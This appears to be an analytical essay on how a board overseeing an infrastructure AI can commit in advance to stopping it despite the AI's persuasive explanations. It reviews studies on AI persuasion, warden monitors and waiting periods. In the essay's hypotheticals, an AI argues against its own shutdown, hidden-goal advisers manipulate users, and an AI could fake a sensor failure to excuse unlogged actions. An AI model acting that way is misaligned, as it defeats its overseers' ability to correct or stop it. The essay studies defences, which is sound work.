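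A larger experiment found no fading over the same period. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, among 400 participants, the gain in humility was almost the same after two weeks as on the day of the dialogue. But becoming humbler after reflection differs from adopting a position someone has argued for, so the political results are probably the better guide to a disputed countermand.

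For a board that can rescind its resolution the same afternoon, the immediate effect matters most. If the effect fades later, that helps only if the decision is still open. The effect may also fade more slowly when the persuader stays around. Most people in these experiments never spoke to that AI again, whereas the water board's AI would be there every working day. *Talk2AI* (2026), which collected conversations over several sessions to study this problem, notes that research has concentrated on single exposures.

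### Changing a mind and changing an action

A countermand is an action, and board members could still carry it out after coming to doubt it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and behaviour in 14,779 people. Conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

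These correlations show that an AI's effect on opinions is a poor basis for predicting its effect on votes. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. But the correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individuals, so they don't show that people signed without being convinced. With only 15 and eight points, they also can't rule out a moderate relationship.

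In the petition experiments, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If a board behaved similarly, its firm members might grow less sure about the stop but still vote for it. The AI would have more success with members who had never liked the idea of running the pumps by hand and needed only a reason to say so.

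The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* found a similar immediate influence on donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

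Other experiments involve a decision with much less at stake, ending a chat with a companion chatbot. These chatbots often respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking, for instance by hinting at something they haven't yet said. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found such tactics in 37% of the replies to 1,200 farewells on popular apps. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The people who stayed were curious or angry, but weren't enjoying themselves more.

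The other experiment is older and involves an actual off switch. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, let 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a robot and then choose whether to turn it off. Participants were more likely to leave it on if it objected, although its plea contained no evidence that turning it off would be a mistake. But they had no particular reason to turn it off, whereas the water board would have an audit finding to consider. *It was Tragic* (2025) describes a later study in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a similar request.

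### Moved or misled

A board that cancels a stop because a sensor really failed has changed its mind for a good reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues call this rational persuasion, in which evidence convinces someone because it holds up when they examine it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

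The board can't reliably judge its risk by watching for manipulative tactics, because a model that uses more of them isn't always more persuasive. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When they told the model to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet it was no better at changing people's views on policy. On health products, it did reverse more preferences when told to manipulate. Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing most, so one population's figures may not hold for another.

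Opinion studies can't supply *s*, because nobody can mark an answer about government policy as correct. The 48% of opponents who changed sides is a mixture of people with good reasons and people without them. In the notation of the threshold formula, the overall share of hearings in which an AI convinces a board is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Suppose the AI persuades a board to carry on 48% of the time, and that *h*, its success rate when stopping would be wrong, is 95%. If stopping is right half the time, sound explanations account for nearly all the reversals, and *s*, the AI's success rate when stopping would be right, is only about 1%. If stopping is right 90% of the time, *s* is about 43%. With losses of 100 for wrongly carrying on and 10 for wrongly stopping, a board in the first case should listen and a board in the second should bind itself, although the AI convinces both equally often.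 An average shift of 12.9 points is even less informative, since it could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people changing sides.

Questions with known answers remove this difficulty. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Participants chose the AI's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. The AI did not cause all of those errors, since people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Its false arguments cut accuracy from 70% to 55%, so on balance they misled about one in five of those who would otherwise have been right. The false arguments became less effective as the quiz went on, while the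 true ones showed no clear decline.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the board's position. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In one experiment, the AI used the last discussion to argue for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. It persuaded 38% of participants who had never learned whether its earlier advice was right if that advice had all been correct, and 48% if it had all been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants had seen the correct answer after each discussion, the AI persuaded 67% of them if its earlier advice had all been correct and 21% if it had all been wrong.

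People can therefore learn to distrust a bad advisor, but they need someone to tell them the right answers. A board can't learn this way if it never finds out whether the AI's past explanations were true. If it learns that they were all true, it may be especially easy to mislead the first time one is false.

In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 changed people's answers 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. If a board were persuaded at the same rates and began 90% sure that stopping was right, being convinced otherwise would raise the chance that stopping was wrong only from 10% to about 12%.

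### From paid volunteers to a board

The 63% figure is an unreliable estimate of the board's *s*. Jones's participants were solving puzzles outside their field, with up to five minutes for each discussion. Most subjects in the other experiments were online survey takers, who were also paid and acted alone. None was a trained overseer who had written down a decision in advance and would be held accountable for abandoning it. Five people deliberating together might catch an error that one would miss, or the first to be convinced might help the AI convince the rest.

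There are some signs that a trained board would resist better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), AI persuasion was less successful after people did a short exercise in which they played the part of a language model to learn how it works. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy hard thinking were the best at resisting. But unlike the quiz takers, the board would be hearing an AI argue about its own conduct, and the AI might know things about that conduct that the members could not check in the time available.

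The experimenters also told their models which answer to defend. A real AI might instead admit that an unlogged action was a mistake. That would lower *s*, which depends on both how often the AI defends a bad action and how often the defence works. If the AI defended one bad action in ten and succeeded with 63% of those defences, *s* would be about 6%.

For a board that is 90% sure and has ten times as much to lose from wrongly carrying on as from wrongly stopping, the threshold is 1.1%, and even 6% is well above it. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 10.6%, so 6% is below it and 63% is far above it. A board with equal losses therefore can't settle the matter from other people's experiments and would need to hold rehearsals with its auditors.

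## Choosing what to restrain: hearing, acting or deciding

Suppose the water board rehearses with its auditors and finds that the AI can talk it out of a justified stop 15% of the time. If the members are 90% sure that unlogged actions call for a stop, 15% is above the threshold even when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so they decide to bind themselves. They still have to choose what to restrain. They can refuse to hear the AI, as Odysseus's crew did with the Sirens, or listen without being able to act, as Odysseus did. They can also give the decision to other people, agree in advance on what would justify cancelling the stop, or attach a penalty to cancelling it.

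Elster and Schelling both catalogued self-binding techniques. The table groups some familiar ones by what they restrain and adds a version for the water board.

| What the commitment restrains | Familiar example | The water board's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Caesar burns Pompey's letters unread | Members take no message from the AI about the audit until the pumps are on manual control |
| Acting | A dieter wires their jaws shut | Members hear the AI but cannot cancel the switch |
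| Deciding | A child asks a friend to pull the string tied to a loose tooth | People who have not heard the AI decide |
| What counts as a reason | An employer fixes the hiring criteria before meeting applicants | Only a sensor fault that engineers confirm can cancel the switch |
| The price of changing course | A smoker bets a friend that they will quit | Members forfeit their fees if they cancel |

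A waiting period, which restrains only the timing of a reversal, can accompany any of these.

### Not hearing the argument

People who know their weaknesses often stop a temptation before it starts. Schelling mentions those who dare not eat the first peanut or start an argument, and those who do embarrassing business by telephone because they fear losing their composure face to face. A board that expects to lose an argument with the AI can likewise refuse to start one. From the time the auditors report unlogged actions until the pumps are on manual control, no member would read or hear anything from the AI about the finding.

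This doesn't depend on the members' judgment in June, because an explanation they have never heard can't sway them. But they also lose everything the explanation might have contained. Caesar spared himself anger by burning Pompey's letters, but he also gave up whatever he could have learned from them about his enemies. Men he had pardoned later helped to kill him, and nobody can now know whether the letters contained a warning.

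Complete silence is also hard to arrange with an AI that runs the network, because it has to send alarms, pressure readings and repair requests. It could put its case into any of these, or make it to an operator who then mentions it to a board member. The board could settle for a partial restraint, such as limiting the AI to one written page. But even the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues limited to short, slow messages matched coached debaters, so a page limit would weaken the AI's case but not make it safe to hear.

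### Hearing it and setting it aside

Members may feel that they could listen and still stop. American courts rely on this kind of self-control. A judge who tries a case without a jury often learns of inadmissible evidence, and appeal courts presume that the judge ignored it.

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this presumption on 265 sitting judges at five conferences. The judges decided short invented cases. For each case, some received only the admissible facts, while others also received an inadmissible one.

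| Forbidden information | What the judges decided | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injured man's offer to settle for $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| His refusal to settle for less than $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A private tape on which a plaintiff tells a lawyer that he never asked for the film credit he is suing over | Rulings for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
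| The sexual history of a woman who reports an assault | Convictions | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| The drugs and gun that a car search turned up | Findings that the police had grounds to search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession obtained after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convictions | 17.7% | 20.7% |

For the tape, the sexual history and the confession, the last column counts only judges who had just ruled the information inadmissible. Of these three, the tape and the sexual history influenced them anyway. The median damages award moved less than the average. The median fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low offer and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high demand. Years on the bench made no detectable difference to how well judges disregarded what they knew.

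The comparison is imperfect for the tape and the sexual history, because judges who chose to admit the information drop out of one group but not the other. The settlement cases avoid this problem, since the judges had nothing to rule on and only read a reminder that the law barred them from using the figure. Those cases are also some evidence against the idea that judges ignored the rules on purpose to reach a fair result, because it's hard to think of a view of fairness on which a man deserves less for a lost arm because he offered to settle for a small sum.

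The search and the confession had no detectable effect. The experiment had enough judges to reveal a difference of 30 percentage points, but it could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. Wistrich and colleagues aren't sure why these two cases differ from the others. They suggest that judges may be more careful when an appeal court is likely to review the decision closely, as it would be in both. If so, a board that expects outsiders to examine any reversal might also be better at disregarding information it is supposed to ignore, though nobody has tested this on boards.

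Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describes a meta-analysis of mock-juror experiments in which inadmissible evidence still had a small but robust influence on verdicts after a judge told jurors to ignore it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it.

Wistrich and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people disregard information more easily when they don't need it for the decision, when it is dull, when they have little else on their minds and, above all, when something has damaged its credibility. The AI's explanation would meet few of these conditions. It would bear directly on the decision whether to stop, it would probably be vivid, and it would arrive during an emergency. Trying to ignore information can even increase its influence.

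A board that wants to avoid this difficulty by not listening should resist adding an exception for important explanations, since someone would have to hear an explanation to judge its importance. Flexible rules of evidence cause the same trouble in court, because they encourage lawyers to show a judge doubtful material in the hope that the judge will admit it. Lawyers have less reason to try this under a flat prohibition.

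### Hearing it without the power to act

The board can keep the information and remove the temptation to use it by giving up control of the changeover. In January it would instruct the network's operators to change to manual control on the auditors' finding, whatever the board tells them in June. Members could then listen to the AI, question it and send an engineer to look at the sensor while the changeover went ahead.

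Their new opinion may still influence whatever they control. Another case in the judges' experiment shows how this can happen. A man convicted of possessing methamphetamine had told prosecutors that he had also helped make the drug in a way that endangered a 15-year-old girl. Prosecutors promised not to use this admission against him. Sentencing guidelines allowed 78 to 97 months for the possession alone. Of the 13 judges who knew nothing about the girl, 12 gave the minimum of 78 months and one went below it. Of the 15 who knew, 13 refused the prosecution's request to move him into a higher range, but they gave him an average of 85.9 months within the original range.

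The groups were small, but the difference is unlikely to be chance, and a board could behave the same way. Members who can't cancel the changeover might slow it down, leave half the pumping stations under the AI's control, or ask the operators every hour whether it is necessary. The January instruction therefore has to fix the changeover's speed, how much of the network it covers, and its minimum duration.

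If the AI convinces members, a commitment of this kind also makes them watch what they now believe is a mistake, and some may look for ways to undo it. Members who never heard the explanation would not have this motive.

### Letting people who have not heard it decide

Some judges in the experiment recognised the problem. Asked to rule in the case of the private tape, several wrote that they would withdraw, and one drew an extra answer box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that courts have one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence, and another decide the case without learning what happened in them. Two judges could do this for each other by swapping roles from case to case. A jury trial offers similar protection, because the judge can examine doubtful evidence while the jury is out of the room.

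On the water board, two members could hear the AI while the other three decided whether to stop. This lets useful information through, which complete silence would not. If the AI says that a sensor failed, the two listeners can request the repair record and pass it to their colleagues once an engineer has checked it.

The arrangement would fail if the listeners passed on the AI's argument along with the record. Listeners it convinced might become its best advocates, and their colleagues might trust them more than they would trust the AI. A safer rule would let the listeners hand over checked documents but not comment on what to conclude from them. The deciding members would also have to stay away from the AI well before June, since an AI that speaks to the whole board every week could start persuading them months before any audit.

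Dividing a decision takes more people and more time. In a court, each new judge has to learn the facts and the law from the beginning. Three members who had kept away from an AI that has more information about the network than anyone would also have to start from the beginning. They would be less exposed to persuasion but would also understand the system less well. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for a stop that depends mainly on whether the audit found unlogged actions. It would be a poor one if the right decision depended on details of pumps and valves that members could learn only through regular contact with the system.

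### Fixing the test before the case arises

Even people who mean to be fair can adjust a standard until it gives the answer they prefer. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), a set of experiments in which people judged men and women for jobs such as police chief. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed themselves to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

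A board that has worked happily with an AI for years might similarly reach a convenient conclusion without having to believe anything false. If the AI had a good maintenance record, members could decide that maintenance was the best sign of reliability. If its maintenance record was poor but its forecasts were accurate, they could decide that forecasts mattered more.

Medicine has tried to prevent this with public registries in which researchers name a trial's main outcome before publishing the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome.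 All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some measure of heart health other than the main one. If registration had not fixed the main measure in advance, the investigators could have presented the favourable one instead, and almost half of the trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. An AI that records thousands of readings a day would have far more results to choose from, and could always show the board a reassuring one.

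Registration arrived for all the trials at the same time, so the before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the large fall in positive results came from the commitment itself. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, a move away from placebo comparisons, because these were about equally common in both periods. But approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer effective treatments to test. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before the registry opened in 2000, so their investigators registered an outcome only after the work was under way.

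The board could apply the same idea by deciding in January to cancel the switch only if engineers read the sensor's own memory and confirm that it lost power during the gap in the log. Members could still listen to anything else the AI said, just as researchers can still report other outcomes, but it wouldn't count towards cancelling. They would have to record whether the evidence met January's test, and outsiders could check the record.

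A fixed test has two weaknesses here that it doesn't have in a drug trial. First, the board can't list every innocent explanation in advance, and a true explanation that it left out wouldn't count. Second, the AI may know the test and has some control over the equipment. If a power cut to one sensor is enough to excuse an unlogged action, a badly behaved AI could cause one. The evidence the test requires should therefore come from devices the AI can't reach.

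### Putting a price on reversal

A penalty leaves the board free to cancel the stop but gives it a reason not to. Suppose the AI has convinced the members, who now think that stopping is wrong with probability *q*. As before, *L* is the loss from wrongly carrying on, and *C* is the loss from wrongly stopping. If *K* is the penalty for cancelling, measured on the same scale, the members will cancel when

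*qC* − (1 − *q*)*L* > *K*

With *L* = 100 and *C* = 10, members who are 95% sure that stopping is wrong expect cancelling to save 9.5 and risk 5, a net gain of 4.5. Any penalty above 4.5 would hold them to the stop. At 99% certainty the net gain is 8.9, so the penalty would have to exceed 8.9. A penalty above 10 would make cancelling a net loss however confident they were, so it has the same effect as removing the option.

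A penalty between these figures stops members who have doubts but not those who are certain. That would be useful if true explanations produced more certainty than false ones. But Jones and colleagues found that an AI changed people's answers almost as often when it argued for a falsehood as for the truth. A penalty may therefore stop a cautious board with a good reason to cancel but not a confident board that the AI has fooled.

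Refunding the penalty if the explanation later proves true would weaken the restraint, even though it sounds fairer. Members who are 95% sure of the explanation would expect to lose only 5, on average, from a refundable penalty of 100. If the AI misled them into being even more certain, the penalty would deter them even less.

Who pays also matters. If the money comes out of the water company's budget, members may treat it as one more operating cost. If it comes out of their own pockets, they may refuse to cancel even when shown a verified repair record. Schelling describes an arrangement that gives the incentive to whoever is supposed to enforce the commitment, instead of charging the person who gives in. The customer of a weight-loss camp agrees that the camp will earn its fee only if it keeps the customer there.

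### Warnings and monitors

All these restraints limit what the board can do or learn. Two recent projects have tried to protect listeners while leaving them free to make up their own minds.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short written warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning explained that AI models can sound confident when they are wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy or another political subject with an AI that tried to change their view. Those who had read the warning changed their views 48.1% less than those who had not (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Also telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable additional effect. Trust in AI generally did not fall significantly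 in either experiment.

This is a large effect for a few sentences of text, but the water board shouldn't subtract it from its own 15%. Members who have rehearsed with their auditors and voted to guard against persuasion have already been warned more strongly than the participants were. The experiments also concerned political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand leave open whether a warning would make people resist accurate information as well.

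A warning changes the choice between binding and listening only if it makes board members resist bad explanations more than good ones. That choice depends on the ratio of *s*, the AI's success rate when stopping is right, to *h*, its success rate when stopping is wrong. If a warning halved both, the ratio would stay the same, and a board that had reason to bind itself before the warning would still have reason to do so.

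Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of resistance in *LLM Wardens*. They asked 120 people to make four decisions with help from an AI adviser: hiring a candidate, granting access to computer files, choosing a business strategy and investing money. The adviser was honest in two decisions and had a hidden goal that didn't suit the user in the other two. Half the conditions added a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent the user private advice when it suspected manipulation. The warden couldn't see the adviser's internal reasoning or block its messages.

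Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The honest advisers' success rate fell by only 8.6 percentage points. The protection was strong in three of the decisions, but in the hiring decision, the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance. The warden there tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

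The warden was a weaker model than the adviser it monitored. In a larger set of simulations that used AI models instead of human users, wardens cut the success rate of hidden goals from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even much weaker wardens gave substantial protection. This is encouraging for a board that can't afford a monitor as capable as the AI it oversees.

If a warden reduced the water board's *s* in the same proportion as in the human experiment, *s* would fall from 15% to about 7%. Suppose *h* also fell by 8.6 points, from 95% to 86.4%. A board that is 90% sure that stopping is right, and would lose equally from either mistake, should then bind itself only if *s* is above 9.6%. With the warden, *s* is below that threshold, so the board could do better by listening, though without one it should bind itself. If the loss from wrongly carrying on is ten times the loss from wrongly stopping, the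 threshold drops to just under 1%, and the board should bind itself even with a warden.

The projection may be too optimistic. Wachowiak and colleagues gave participants the facts needed for a good decision, and the warden could compare the adviser's recommendation with those facts. A warden that reads the water board's conversation cannot independently check whether a sensor failed in March. It could flag that the AI had offered no evidence, which would help, but it might not flag a false account that was calm and detailed.

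In the experiment, when a false alarm from the warden made people wary of an honest request for access to a folder, they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading a single file. A board in doubt could do the same by restoring the AI's control over one pumping station while engineers checked the rest of its claims.

### When the AI's message is a true warning

Suppose the AI correctly warns in June that closing the valve at the hill reservoir by hand, at the present pressure, will burst a water main. The board may be right to stop the AI and still need this warning. If the board has cut off all messages, it will burst the main. A commitment can avoid this by letting the engineers who carry out the changeover receive safety information without giving them authority to cancel the work. The AI could still abuse the channel by describing every changeover as dangerous, so the engineers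 would need a fallback procedure that they had tested without its help.

A different kind of true message, such as the report of a failed sensor, explains the unlogged actions themselves. This message will keep most of its value for a day, because the sensor's memory and the repair record will still exist, especially if the engineers copy them at the moment of the switch. There will be time to check them while the AI has no control over the pumps. The board can therefore stop the AI first and listen to it afterwards, though this means running the pumps by hand for a day.

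Stopping the AI before hearing an explanation protects the board only if there is also a fixed test for restarting it. Without that test, members who hear an unchecked explanation on Tuesday can be as wrong about it as they would have been on Monday, and restart an AI that should have stayed off.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that stopping is right with a probability of 90%. Wrongly carrying on or restarting loses 100, and an unnecessary permanent stop loses 10, 1 of it on the first day. The AI can convince an unaided board 95% of the time when stopping is wrong and 15% of the time when it is right. Engineers can verify a repair record in 80% of cases where stopping is wrong and 0.5% of cases where it is right.

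| The board's rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Hear the AI, then decide whether to stop | 13.6 |
| Stop for a day, hear the AI, then decide whether to restart | 13.6 |
| Stop and never restart | 1.0 |
| Stop for a day and restart only if engineers verify the repair record | 0.7 |

If the board stops the AI for a day and then trusts its own conviction, it ends up no better off than if it had listened at the start. Stopping the AI permanently avoids nearly all of the loss from listening, but the board then never benefits from explanations that are true. If the board instead uses the repair record to decide whether to restart the AI, it reverses four out of five needless stops after one day and rarely restarts an AI it was right to stop.

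This works only when a short stop does little harm and can be reversed. If running the pumps by hand could contaminate the supply within hours, the first day might account for most of the 10, and listening afterwards would save very little. Deleting the AI would be worse still, because the board could then neither restart it nor hear its explanation. The board's first response to an audit finding should therefore be the mildest stop that takes the pumps out of the AI's control.

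## Setting a waiting period

Once the operators have moved the pumps to manual control, the board can listen to the AI without leaving it in charge, but it still has to decide how soon members may vote to hand control back. If they can vote the same day, an AI that persuades them could be running the network again within hours. A cooling-off period could prevent this, but the term covers two kinds of rule. A right to undo lets people reverse a decision for a fixed time after making it, while a delay makes them wait before the decision takes effect.

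A waiting period before a commitment can easily turn into a right to cancel afterwards. In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before entering into a loan secured on the borrower's home. Negotiators from the House and Senate then changed this to a right to cancel within three days after signing. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, notes that the negotiators gave no reason for the change. But it meant that a borrower who did nothing during the three days would end up with a loan, rather than without one as under the House version.

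### The right to undo

A Federal Trade Commission rule from the early 1970s gives Americans three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. Under a 2011 directive, buyers in the European Union have 14 days to withdraw from most purchases made online, by phone or on the doorstep, without giving a reason. The American rule was a response to high-pressure selling. Its supporters pointed out that customers can leave a shop to get away from a seller, but can't do that when the seller is in their home. The water board has a similar problem, because it can't easily walk away from an AI that runs its network.

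Few buyers use the American right to cancel within three days. In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, most of them home-improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none reported using the right.

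The right to cancel may still be useful despite these figures. Most of the buyers in the 1981 survey were happy with what they had bought. In a 2024 Marketplace interview, *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, Sovern raised the possibility that sellers also offer better deals because they know customers can cancel. Some online shoppers may use the right too much. *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* argues that the European rule encourages people to order goods they are ready to send back.

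But people will probably keep some purchases they should cancel. They tend to value a thing more once they think of it as theirs, and they discount evidence that they chose badly. They also overestimate how likely they are to cancel later, so the right to cancel can make them easier to sell to. Nearly a third of the businesses in Sovern's survey believed that it made customers more willing to buy. A board that restarted the AI, thinking it could always shut the system down again, might make the same mistake.

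Another problem was that about 82% of the buyers in the 1981 survey received their goods only after the three days had passed, so by the deadline they had learned little about the product since signing.

### Asking people to decide again

Reminding buyers in person that they can cancel seems to make them more likely to do so. Among businesses that did this as well as giving written notice, 27% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 53% of those that gave only written notice. The businesses chose whether to give the reminder, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

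In an Australian experiment reported in Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016), nobody changed their original choice when they had to contact the researchers to do so. When the researchers contacted participants and asked them to choose again, 30% switched to the alternative. The brief doesn't give the number of participants, so the 30% is only a rough guide. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, has since supported a similar approach. Its *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* recommends replacing the cooling-off period of ten business days for unsolicited sales with a requirement that the customer opt in.

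For the water board, this favours a delay over a right to undo. The AI would stay off unless members voted to restart it at the end of the wait, and someone would have to raise the question again and call that vote. Members should also avoid a provisional vote on the day they hear the AI. In the Australian experiment, 70% of people kept their first choice even when asked to reconsider. Many may have kept it because they liked it, but a board member who has already voted to restart will probably find it harder to vote against restarting two weeks later.

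### Delays before a decision takes effect

The best-studied delays apply to handguns. Many American states have made buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in death rates in states that adopted a wait with changes elsewhere between 1970 and 2014. It found that waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%, with no significant change in other homicides. A narrower comparison gave the same figure. It used a 1994 federal law that forced 19 states to adopt a five-day wait, so those states had not chosen the wait in response to their own crime rates. The law also required background checks, and the researchers tried to separate their effect from that of the wait.

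The evidence on suicide is less settled. Luca and colleagues found a fall of 7% to 11% in gun suicides, but the result did not hold up when they allowed for each state's own long-term trend. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found a fall of 12%, with a further reduction for each extra day of waiting. However, when states repealed their waits, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% and gun suicides by only 4.5%. Removing a delay in getting a gun can't easily explain that pattern, so something else was probably changing in those states too. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that, in the wider research, waits may reduce gun suicides but the evidence on homicides is limited, which is almost the opposite of what Luca and colleagues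 found.

A waiting period is also less effective when people can avoid it. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. The water board would have the same problem if an operator could quietly return one pumping station to the AI's control during the wait.

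Waiting periods delay people with good reasons to hurry as well as those acting rashly, and gun buyers have challenged such periods in court. The Supreme Court declined to review Maine's 72-hour wait in October 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law*). A month later, a federal court halted New Mexico's seven-day wait (Edwards, 2026, *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court*). The board would impose its wait on itself, but the wait would delay a true explanation from the AI as long as a false one.

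Some countries delay divorce. Since 2008, South Korean couples who agree to divorce have had to wait three months if they have a child to raise and one month if they don't. Under China's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, either spouse can withdraw a joint application to register a divorce within 30 days. Both must then come back in person during the next 30 days, or the application lapses. The Chinese rule thus requires a fresh decision after the delay, which American consumer law does not require. A fall in divorces after such a law wouldn't show that couples were deciding better, since some may have given up on the process.

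Governments have also tried waiting periods before war. In 1913 and 1914 the US secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, signed more than two dozen treaties that sent disputes to a standing commission if diplomacy failed. The commission normally had a year to investigate and report, and neither country could begin hostilities before it did. Afterwards each was free to act. Governments hardly ever used the commissions, so the treaties provide little evidence about whether delay prevents wars. But unlike a plain cooling-off period, they required someone to investigate the facts while the parties waited.

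### How quickly an AI's influence fades

In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern quotes the economists Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh, who say a cooling-off period works only if, before it ends, the buyer's sense of risk has returned to normal and the buyer is no longer exposed to the seller's techniques. An opinion formed in conversation with an AI lasts longer than anger at a spouse or a neighbour, which may pass in a few days.

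In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of an AI's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Suppose the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day. If *R*(*t*) is the share that remains after *t* days, then

*R*(*t*) = *R*(30)^(*t*/30)

By this estimate, 90% to 92% of the effect would remain after three days and 62% to 67% after 14. The effect would take 20 to 24 days to halve. A board that copied the American three-day rule would vote with nearly all of the AI's influence still in place, and the European 14-day period would remove only about a third of it.

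Assuming the same constant rate of decay gives a very different answer for the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, where Hackenburg and colleagues measured a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. At that rate, the effect would halve about every 110 days, and 83% of it would remain after a month. Even if the true figure at ten months was 0.4 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, 71% would remain after a month. Projecting the one-month result above forward at its own rate implies that practically nothing should be left after ten months.

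So no single constant rate fits both results. Differences between the two projects may account for some of the mismatch, but opinions may also drift back quickly at first and then more slowly, as memories often do. A simple curve of that shape is

*R*(*t*) = (1 + *t*)^(−*b*)

With *b* between 0.25 and 0.30, it matches the one-month result and predicts that 18% to 24% of the effect will remain after ten months. The measured share was about 15%, with a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 26%.

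| Time since the conversation | Constant rate, from the one-month result | Constant rate, from the ten-month result | Fast at first, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 90–92% | 98% | 66–70% |
| 7 days | 79–82% | 96% | 54–59% |
| 14 days | 62–67% | 92% | 45–50% |
| 30 days | 36–42% | 83% | 36–42% |
| 10 months | Under 0.1% | 15% | 18–24% |

The curve in the last column is only an illustration, because neither project measured opinions between the first day and the thirtieth, the period that matters most to the board. But under any of these assumptions, at least two-thirds of the effect remains after a three-day wait, and at least a third remains after a month.

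All these figures also apply only if the AI stops talking. The water board's AI could bring up the failed sensor in every daily report, and each reminder might restore whatever influence had faded since the last. During the wait, the AI's data and safety warnings should therefore go only to engineers who will not vote on the restart.

### What a wait can't do by itself

True explanations may lose their influence along with false ones, so the fact that most of the influence is gone after two or three months is not enough reason for the board to wait that long. The participants in these experiments had no reason to remember good arguments and forget bad ones, and nobody checked anything for them in the meantime.

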